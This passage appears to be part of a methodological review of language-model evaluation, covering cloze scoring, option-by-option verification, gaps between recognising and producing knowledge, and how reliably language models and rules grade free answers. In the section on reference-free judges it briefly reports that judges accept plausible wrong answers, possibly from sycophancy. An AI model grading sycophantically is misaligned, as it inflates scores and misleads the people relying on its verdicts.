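Oh and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, then asked whether models that can answer questions can also evaluate answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, four models did worse at evaluating answers than at answering the questions. In some cases, though, a model accurately evaluated answers in areas where it lacked competence. The overall result is compatible with the multiple-choice findings, because an evaluator, unlike a model choosing from a list, has no guarantee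 that one of the answers is right.

Tests with images have found gaps in both directions. In *GuessBench* (2025), a model has to identify structures that players built in the game Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 40% of them, but when the experimenters gave it the answers and asked for pictures of such builds, 80% of its pictures were acceptable. The picture task is less strict, because many different pictures can show a castle, while a guess has to name the object the builder had in mind. In *GENIUS* (2026), by contrast, image models often answered questions about a request correctly but then failed to draw the requested image. Whether production looks easier than recognition depends partly on how many outputs count as correct.

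### Missing knowledge, weak access or an unfamiliar format

A model that selects the correct answer but can't write it may lack the knowledge and work it out from the options, for example by elimination or working backward. It may also know the fact but fail to retrieve it, or it may be unfamiliar with the open-ended format.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot access. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the source text that precedes it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, two questions might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig,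 and the other two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

The definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model had an independent 93% chance of success on each task and question, 99.5% of facts would count as encoded and only 75% as known. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

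The results for reversed questions are better evidence of a retrieval problem. Models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to write the answer, but no worse in multiple choice. If the reversed fact were missing from the models, their multiple-choice results should have been worse too.

Unfamiliarity with a format also seems to matter, at least in small models. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 multiple-choice items into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings in each format. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, solved 76.7% of the test items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

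Lucky guesses can raise the first figure considerably. A model that guessed separately on every wording would solve 50% of the items as true/false questions and about 16% as four-option questions, so it would solve about 58% in at least one format. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in all four formats, because two of them require the model to write the answer.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues then trained GLM4-9B on other items in all four formats. After training, the model solved 92.2% of the test items in at least one format and 19.6% in all four. Training might have taught the model new facts as well as new formats, so they also compared two smaller training sets of equal size. One contained only multiple-choice questions, while the other presented a random 30% of its items in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice.

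| Training | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Right in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of items in four formats | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All items in four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

In the results shown here, more multiple-choice training improved only the multiple-choice score, while training on the mixed set of the same size also improved open-ended answers. This is good evidence that practice with a format makes some knowledge easier to use. But the benefit may not extend far beyond similar questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, training on all four formats raised open-ended accuracy only from 23.4% to 24.6%.

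Model size had a larger effect than training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the items in all four formats before this training, more than GLM4-9B did after it. Unfamiliar formats therefore explain some of the gap in small models, but even after training on all four formats, GLM4-9B still failed in at least one format on most of the items it could solve in another.

### Claims that need recognition and claims that need production

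Selecting the right answer can be evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge in some form, provided that luck and clues in the options don't explain the choice. The evidence is stronger if the model can also produce the knowledge without seeing options, as when it can name the club where Oasis first played but can't name the band when given the club. Failure to answer an open-ended question is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Before concluding that it is, an evaluator should also reverse the question, let the model reason and sample several answers.

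An evaluator who claims that users would get an answer from a model has to test whether the model produces it under the conditions of use. A researcher who asks GPT-4o who wrote a little-cited paper will usually receive the wrong names, even if the model could have picked the right ones from a list. Answers that appear only under repeated sampling don't support the claim either, unless the product can identify the correct sample. A developer who prunes a model therefore needs to test its answers to open-ended questions before release, even if its multiple-choice score hasn't changed.

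## Cloze scoring and judging options one at a time

Cloze scoring and one-at-a-time verification never show the model more than one option at a time. This is meant to keep the model from comparing the options and working backward from them, as it can when it sees them all. Both methods keep the test's fixed options, so a program can still do the grading. If the model wrote its own answer without any options, someone would have to grade it.

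### How cloze scoring picks an answer

In cloze scoring, the evaluator places each option's text after the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

score(option) = Σ log P(token *j* | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, usually after a correction for length or for common words.

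*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. The table uses invented token probabilities to show the arithmetic.

| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.015 | −4.20 | −4.20 | −1.40 |
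| Puddle | 0.010 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.77 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002, 0.6 | −6.73 | −3.36 | −0.48 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001, 0.5 | −7.60 | −3.80 | −0.76 |

The raw sum favors short options, so "cup" scores highest. Dividing by the number of tokens or characters puts "whirlpool bath" first instead. But averaging per token also raises "coffee cup" from last place to second, only because "cup" is easy to predict after "coffee".

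The correction for common words, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises an option's probability. Suppose that without the question, the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.005 and "whirlpool bath" 0.000004. The question then makes "cup" three times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 300 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score.

PMI also helps with a problem that dividing by length doesn't address. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. Probabilities add up to 1, so this leaves less for the option "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 must name the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test-maker writes "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada"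 gets the higher probability.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that split probability can't change the answer when the top option leads the runner-up by more than the probability left for all other texts. If the top option has 60% and the runner-up has 25%, only 15% is left. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of the runner-up, it would reach only 40%. In the bath example, the four options together have less than 3% of the probability, so the condition isn't met.

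The choice of correction can change a score as much as the choice of format. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Holtzman and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-3 model without giving it solved examples. For the "question hidden" column, they ranked the options by their probability after a short generic phrase.

| Benchmark | Question hidden | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
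| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

No method scores highest on all four benchmarks, and the first column suggests why. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions, the answer GPT-3 rated most likely without the question was correct only 10.6% of the time, far below chance. The correct answers there tend to be unusual phrases, and PMI corrects for their low probability. On HellaSwag, the answer rated most likely without the question was correct more often than chance, so PMI removes a useful clue.

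An evaluator who tries every correction and reports the best one is tuning the test to the model. Gu and colleagues avoid this in their OLMES standard by fixing one correction for each benchmark, based on results from 15 models. For example, they use PMI for OpenBookQA and divide by character count for HellaSwag. On average, a model scores at most about one point lower this way than with its own best correction. They apply no correction to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because dividing by character count raised some models' scores there only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

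### Small and partly trained models

Cloze scoring is most useful for models that haven't yet learned to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, throughout its training. With lettered options, it scored at chance on MMLU until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. After that, its lettered-option score overtook its cloze score, which leveled off.

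Finished models showed a similar division. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the 15 models scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. OLMES therefore requires testing models in both formats and reporting the higher score.

This rule lets weak and strong models appear in the same table, but their scores may come from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports a cloze score of 54.2% for Llama 2 7B and a multiple-choice score of 67.3% for Llama 2 13B, a gap of 13.1 points. Hugging Face's leaderboard used cloze scoring for both models, and the gap was only 6.3 points. Some of the larger gap may therefore reflect the 13B model's skill at answering with option letters rather than its knowledge of science.

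Newer evidence also favors cloze scoring early in training. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for test setups that help developers choose training data. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, which differed only in their training text, at 11 checkpoints during training. They judged a setup good if its scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

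Qian and colleagues could compare formats only in Norwegian and Finnish. When two setups differed only in format, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons and lettered options won 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. They consider this change suggestive, since it is based on only three models. A hybrid format, which lists the options without letters and then scores the text of each one, also did well for the larger models in Norwegian.

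How evaluators recorded the result mattered even more for the small models. Recording the probability of the correct answer won 93% of comparisons, compared with 6% for recording only whether the model was right. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 20% while a wrong option stays at 30%, the model has improved, but its accuracy on that item is still zero.

These choices can affect which data a developer uses. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models with two setups and got largely opposite orders. One setup used cloze scoring and accuracy, and the other used answer letters and the probability of the correct answer. The setups also differed in three other settings, so format alone may not explain the reversal. The experiment can't establish which ranking was right, because a setup can meet all three criteria and still measure a narrow ability.

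### Which questions suit cloze scoring

The best format also depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters in both formats. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent when the prompts contained no solved examples.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letters | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 | Letters, by 36.3 points |
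| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 | Letters, by 29.7 points |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 | Letters, by 29.6 points |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 | Letters, by 26.5 points |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 | Letters, by 23.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 65.6 | 58.1 | Cloze, by 7.5 points |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 | Cloze, by 17.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 | Cloze, by 36.4 points |

The models did better with letters on the five sets of ordinary questions and better with cloze scoring on the three text-completion sets. Besides HellaSwag, these are PIQA, which asks how to achieve a practical goal, and WinoGrande, which asks which person or thing fits a gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that completing a text resembles what models do in training, whereas many ordinary questions call for comparing the options.

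Solved examples weaken this division considerably. Lee and colleagues report that the gaps shrink but often remain even with ten examples. Their results for individual models vary more. The table shows accuracy in percent for two base models.

| Model and benchmark | Letters, no examples | Letters, two examples | Cloze, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 56.5 | 77.6 |
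| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B, PIQA | 55.9 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B, WinoGrande | 68.4 | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Without examples, both models scored at chance on HellaSwag when they had to answer with a letter, so the prompt probably didn't make the task clear. With two examples, Mistral Small did about as well with letters as with cloze scoring on HellaSwag, and better with letters on the other two benchmarks. For a strong enough model, the apparent advantage of cloze scoring on text completion may mostly come from an unclear prompt.

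Unclear prompts may also have lowered the cloze scores on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues put each option directly after the question, without the word "Answer:" that Gu and colleagues use. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 45.9% to 65.9%. Lee and colleagues also divided by the number of tokens on every benchmark, although Gu and colleagues had found PMI better on OpenBookQA.

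Examples in the prompt can also lower a model's score in a given format. With no examples, Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.3% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 35.5% with cloze scoring. With ten examples, it scored 32.5% with letters and 38.2% with cloze scoring. The better format for a small model can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues then tried to choose the better format for each item, first by writing grammatical rules that assigned incomplete sentences to cloze scoring and questions beginning with "which" to letters. A classifier trained on these rules lowered accuracy on most benchmarks, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA and 8 on MMLU, compared with using the better single format for the whole benchmark. Grammar is evidently a poor guide to the format in which a model will answer a question correctly.

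A second classifier was trained on the models' successes and failures in each format. It raised average accuracy by 6 to 7 points on the three text-completion benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed formats often underestimate models. But the classifier's input included the index of the answer, apparently the correct one. Suppose a model always picks A when it has to give a letter, and gets 60% of two-option items right with cloze scoring. A classifier given the key could choose the letter format whenever the key is A and cloze scoring whenever it is B. The model would then score about 80% with no change in its knowledge.

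In one result, Qwen3 0.6B gained 28.3 points on WinoGrande and reached 81.2%, while the much larger Qwen3 8B Base reached 71.3% under the same procedure. The classifier was given the answer's position, so gains like this are weak evidence of hidden ability until someone repeats the experiment without that information.

### Models that reason before answering

Cloze scoring works poorly with reasoning models because it measures the options' probabilities directly after the question, before the model has written any of the reasoning it relies on for hard problems. Chandak and colleagues consider it unclear how the format could accommodate them.

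If the model reasons before the options are scored, its reasoning will usually end with an answer, and each option's probability will then depend heavily on how closely it matches the wording of that answer. If the model had just concluded that the person needs a bathtub, "whirlpool bath" might still get a low score. It makes more sense in this case to grade the answer the model has written.

### Judging each option separately

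One-at-a-time verification lets a model reason about each option before it gives a verdict. It requires more than choosing from a list, where the model only has to rank the key above the distractors. The model must also have a standard for when an answer is good enough and apply it correctly every time.

Small error rates therefore add up. A model that gets each verdict right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all four right on only 66% of items. With ten options, that falls to 35%. Errors on the same item probably tend to occur together, which would make the real decline smaller, but verification scores from tests with different numbers of options still aren't directly comparable.

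Verifying an option can be easier or harder than writing an answer. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that can write it can also verify any option by comparing the two. If there are many correct answers, writing one may be easier than verifying one. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two networks with different structures. A model can do this by giving one network more connections than the other, but it may be very hard to tell whether two given networks have the same structure.

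In tests, Qwen models scored much higher on multiple choice than on verification or free answers, on both MMLU-Pro and difficult mathematics problems. Verification and free-answer scores were close to each other, though smaller models were worse at verification. Even the largest models tested, with 32 billion parameters, reached only about 60% on free answers.

Chandak and colleagues argue that adding "none of the above" to the options essentially turns multiple choice into verification, because the model must judge whether each option is correct. The argument is only partly convincing, since the model can still compare the other options.

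### Agreement with rule-based grading in mathematics

To find out which format best reflects what a model can write, Chandak and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers are numbers or formulas that a rule-based program called MATH-Verify can grade. Other researchers had already made a multiple-choice version of the same problems.

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH. For each problem, they treated MATH-Verify's verdict on the model's free answer as the truth and measured how well each other method's result agreed with it. The table gives this agreement as Scott's pi, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

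| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| One-at-a-time verification | 0.43 |
| Reference-free judging by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Cloze results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem, which is unsurprising because the model had to assign a probability to the result of a difficult calculation without doing it. Multiple choice gave much higher accuracy than the other methods. In 85% of the cases where it disagreed with MATH-Verify, multiple choice counted the problem as solved although the model's free-form answer was wrong.

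A 1.7-billion-parameter grader that was given a reference answer did better than a 671-billion-parameter grader that wasn't. The smaller model only had to check whether two expressions were equivalent, while the larger one had to work out whether the answer was right.

Verification can estimate average accuracy well and still misgrade many individual problems. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at these averages means that verification and MATH-Verify disagreed on roughly 28% of the problems. Out of 1,000 problems, verification would mark about 130 wrong answers as correct and about 150 correct answers as wrong. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but they would still mislead anyone using the results to find out which kinds of problems the model can solve.

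The experiment's design somewhat favors answer matching, because it grades the same written answers that MATH-Verify graded. Multiple choice and verification ask the model to respond again, and its success on a problem may vary between attempts. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the problems, never solves another 40%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Two separate sets of its free answers, both graded perfectly, would then agree with a pi of only 0.80. Chandak and colleagues could have measured this effect by grading a second set of free answers.

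The gap between verification and free answers would still be large even with run-to-run variation of that size. But the result comes from one fairly small model and one set of mathematics problems, where cloze scoring is especially disadvantaged and answers are unusually easy to match. Answer matching also agreed best with human graders on questions from other subjects.

### Cloze tests of hazardous knowledge

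Clues in the options are a particular problem when a test is meant to show that a model doesn't know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public four-option biology test that experts designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

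They trained their models only until they reached about 50% on this test, so the unfiltered model scored about 25 points above blind guessing. If clues in the options let a model with no relevant knowledge score 35%, even perfect filtering would lower the score by only 15 points, and the filtered model would seem to have kept some of the knowledge.

To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues made two more versions of the test. One is a subset of multiple-choice items selected to resist shortcuts. The other is a cloze subset, and they wrote a prompt to check whether each question would work in that format. In the cloze version, a model can't compare the options or look for the odd one out.

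A model's score on the cloze version isn't directly comparable with its multiple-choice score. Gu and Lee found that changing the format alone can move a score by tens of points in either direction, so a lower score on the cloze version doesn't measure how much the model had relied on shortcuts. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models on the same version is more informative. If filtering removed the knowledge, the filtered model should do worse on both versions.

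Cloze scoring also leaves some clues to the answer, because one option may be more probable than the others even without the question. GPT-3, for example, scored 43.5% on HellaSwag with the passage hidden. Evaluators can check for this by scoring the options after "Answer:" alone. A model may also get a low cloze score on a fact it can state correctly, because it gives a different wording higher probability.

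O'Brien and colleagues have evidence of the filtered models' ignorance that depends less on the test's format. They trained these models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats to see how easily someone could restore the missing abilities. The filtered models were much more resistant to this than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. If the filtered models had contained the knowledge but been unable to express it in the test's format, the extra training should have restored their scores quickly.

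## How reliably free answers can be graded

When a model writes its own answer, its score depends partly on the grader. Evaluators use five main grading methods. A program can look for an exact string or compare numbers and formulas by rule. A language model can compare the answer with a reference (answer matching), judge it without one (reference-free judging), or score it against a rubric, a written description of what a good answer contains. A grader makes a false negative when it rejects a right answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one.

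### Strings, numbers and formulas

Exact string matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list of references. It typically errs by rejecting a right answer that is worded differently, such as "JFK" when the list contains only "John F. Kennedy". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens. They collected 141 answers that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B gave to factual questions. Human annotators judged 115 of them right and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the right answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

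Such one-sided errors can mislead a developer who bases decisions on the grades. Feng and colleagues asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, then used exact-match grades to choose between these stated probabilities and several alternatives, including adjusted versions of them. The alternatives scored higher, because lower confidence looks more accurate when the grader marks many right answers wrong. Under human grades, they did worse than the original probabilities. Using the alternatives, a product that showed only answers with a probability of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100, and only eight more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

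Counting the words that an answer shares with the reference is an unreliable way to grade it, because an answer can repeat the relevant wording and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about fire-safety law that South Korea's National Fire Agency had answered. When the models had the relevant legal texts, the small Exaone 3.5 2.4B scored 37.1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and GPT-4o scored 26.5. But a language model that compared the answers with the agency's accepted only 14% of Exaone's and 59% of GPT-4o's.

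For numbers, a program usually allows some difference from the key, but the right limit depends on the question. Chandak and colleagues set a limit of 1% for their human graders, which seems reasonable for a measurement. But if the test-maker calculated a weight of 50 newtons with gravity rounded to 10, a model that used 9.8 would get 49 and fail. The same limit is much too generous for years, since 1799 is within 1% of 1789. When the key is 0, as in the entropy question mentioned earlier, a 1% limit allows no difference at all.

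### Matching a reference and judging without one

To test language models as graders, Chandak and colleagues first had people grade free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered a separate set of 200 MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, for totals of 800 and 792 responses. For each dataset, two members of the research team independently compared the responses with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators when needed. They also rated whether each question made sense without its options and had only one correct answer. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that passed both checks with both annotators.

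In answer matching, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with a human annotator almost as closely as the two annotators agreed with each other. The larger DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout were within the range of human disagreement. Reference-free judges agreed less with the human grades, and multiple-choice results agreed least. The methods ranked in the same order in the experiment on mathematics problems, where a program supplied the true grades.

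Reference-free judges typically err by accepting plausible wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, this accounted for more than 80% of errors. Chandak and colleagues suggest that judges often accept an answer because it looks right, without working through the problem, and that sycophancy, a tendency to please, may contribute. A judge is also unlikely to notice a mistake it would make itself.

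These errors inflate scores. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts eight of its wrong answers and rejects two of its right ones, its score rises from 60% to 66%.

However, the people in this study also graded against the reference. If a reference was wrong, they would normally have rejected a right answer and accepted one that repeated the mistake. A model using the same reference would have agreed with them, while a reference-free judge that recognized the right answer would have been counted as wrong. Some of the errors counted against reference-free judges may therefore be errors in the answer key. The experiment shows that language models can apply a reference much as people do, but not how often the resulting grades are correct.

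The annotators also followed much the same rule about extra and missing detail as the matching model, which makes agreement easier. The selection of questions made it easier still by removing many items from law, psychology and history, where an answer is harder to state in a few words.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, found even closer agreement. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and reading questions by matching them to reference answers. Two people then graded 400 of these answers without seeing Gemini's grades. Cohen's kappa was 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. These annotators also worked from the reference answers, so the result has the same limitation.

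### Wrong and incomplete references

Answer matching typically errs by rejecting a correct answer that the reference leaves out. If a question asks for a country that borders France and the reference is "Spain", a matching model that follows the reference will reject "Italy". References also go out of date, for example when they name the holder of an office or a record.

To measure these gaps, Feng and colleagues asked annotators to check answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The answers came from EVOUNA, a collection of replies by five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to general-knowledge questions. EVOUNA labels each reply as correct or incorrect according to its references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong. If 70 of 100 answers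 were labeled correct, about 67 of those would be right, along with nine of the 30 labeled incorrect, so the true score would be about 76%.

A language model that grades answers using only the references can do little when the references are incomplete. In an earlier sample, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were marked wrong based on the references but that people judged right. Graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also received facts from an outside source gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

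Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, a grading method that accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error. For other answers, it uses a short factual note drawn from Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it toward supporting evidence. On new answers from EVOUNA, FactForm withheld 8% of the credit that right answers deserved, while a grader that used only the references and gave yes-or-no verdicts withheld 20%. But FactForm gave wrong answers 7% of full credit, compared with 3% for the simpler grader.

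People also find it harder to agree on whether an answer is factually correct than on whether it matches a reference. The annotators who checked facts in Feng and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.95 in Chauhan and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from the sample, since Feng and colleagues included every answer on which FactForm disagreed with a reference-based language model. But annotators who share a reference also have fewer questions to decide for themselves, such as how precise an answer must be, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that the reference is correct.

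Some tasks have too many valid answers to list as references. If a task asks for a network in which every point has exactly three connections, matching answers to a reference network would reject other valid solutions. A program can instead check any answer by counting the connections at each point. Chandak and colleagues note that answer matching is also unsuitable for translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs. Graders can run computer programs against test cases, but many other long answers need a rubric.

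### Rubrics for long answers

A rubric lists what an answer should contain or describes what each score means. A grader using one can wrongly give credit to an answer that mentions the right ideas but connects them incorrectly. For example, if the rubric requires an answer to say that evaporating sweat cools the skin, the sentence "the skin cools down, which makes sweat evaporate" contains every important word but reverses cause and effect.

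A simple grading procedure can match experts' scores more closely than an elaborate one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, an April 2026 RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues, compared five ways of using a language model to score open-ended answers one at a time, without a reference answer. The comparison covered five models and four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The simplest method, a single rubric, reduced the average difference from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any other method.

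Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results than simpler methods. So did two ways of using software to improve the grading prompt, which often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. A checklist sometimes helped with small models or tasks with many criteria, but it had no general advantage. In several cases, the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as human graders who weren't experts in the subject. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default and suggest it could replace or assist such non-experts. However, they measured the average size of the error, which doesn't show whether the graders were too generous or too strict.

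Studies of students' answers are less encouraging. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters judge whether answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met particular rubric items. Average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the subject, the size of the models and how the question was asked. Random guessing would average 50%, because each decision was yes or no.

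The models were consistent even when they were wrong. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for each verdict five times, all five agreed in 89.5% of cases. But on average, at least 22% of the majority verdicts were wrong. Even if every verdict that was not unanimous was wrong, at least a tenth of all verdicts must have been both unanimous and wrong. Repeating the question reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

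Evaluators can instead ask the grader to rate its confidence and pass the doubtful cases to a person. This worked better than counting votes, but the amount of human work it saved varied widely by subject. With an error rate of at most 10%, the larger models could handle 31% of the verdicts in general science, 17% in electronics and only 4% in chemistry.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, found a similar contrast between consistency and accuracy. Three models, from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each scored 996 science answers three times. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Their agreement with the dataset's official labels was much lower, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.59.

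The choice of grader could also change the result considerably. By the official labels, about 25% of the answers were correct. The published error figures imply that the GPT model passed the same share, because it wrongly accepted as many answers as it wrongly rejected. The Qwen model passed only about 17%. Part of this difference comes from the fixed pass mark of 3 out of 4, which fewer answers reach under a strict grader, even if it ranks them in much the same order.

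These results are consistent with the near-perfect agreement on short factual answers. Students often write something vague or partly correct, and deciding whether it is good enough takes much more interpretation than checking a name or number. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader with a kappa of 0.95 on short answers will do as well on essays.

### How grading errors change a score

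If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of error, the effect on a model's score follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, FN the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

observed accuracy = *p*(1 − FN) + (1 − *p*)FP

Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the fire-safety questions and a second copy of GPT-4o grade its answers against the agency's. Two of the researchers then graded the answers themselves, using the official answers and the relevant laws, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The table shows the results as shares of all answers.

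| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 62.1%. The 10.8% that GPT-4o wrongly rejected is a share of all answers, so the false-negative rate is 10.8/72.0, or 15.0% of the right answers. The false-positive rate is 0.9/28.0, or 3.2% of the wrong ones. Putting these into the formula gives the grader's figure:

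0.720 × 0.850 + 0.280 × 0.032 = 0.612 + 0.009 = 0.621

The grader agreed with the human judges on 88.3% of the answers, and Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.74. The score it gave was still almost ten points too low because nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong.

Chae and colleagues found two main reasons for the wrong rejections. GPT-4o sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific, and it tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a brief official answer. Its prompt required an answer to be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", but included no instructions for grading additional detail. Wrong acceptances were rarer and included general answers that left out something essential, such as the responsible ministry.

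An evaluator can turn the formula around to estimate the true accuracy from the observed score:

*p* = (observed accuracy − FP)/(1 − FN − FP)

In the main test, with the relevant laws supplied, GPT-4o scored 59.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 18.0%. The correction raises GPT-4o's score to about 68% and leaves Qwen3-8B's at 18%. A strict grader wrongly rejects more answers from a strong model, because more of that model's answers are right, so the gap between the models looks smaller than it is. These estimates assume the grader has the same error rates for both models, but Chae and colleagues measured those rates only on GPT-4o's answers. The correction is most reliable when people have checked a sample of answers from each model.

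The next table applies the formula to the graders Feng and colleagues compared on EVOUNA. BEM is a small language model trained to recognize equivalent answers. The last two columns show the scores each grader would give to models with true accuracies of 70% and 30%.

| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Score if 70% are right | Score if 30% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
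| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 13% | 6% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% | 52% | 26% |
| BEM | 15% | 40% | 71% | 53% |
| Language model with references, yes or no | 20% | 3% | 57% | 26% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 66% | 33% |

BEM's accuracy estimate is the closest to the true value for the stronger model, but only because its many errors happen to cancel. For the weaker model, its estimate is 23 points too high. Comparing a grader's average with a human average on one model is therefore a poor check, and the evaluator needs to know how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

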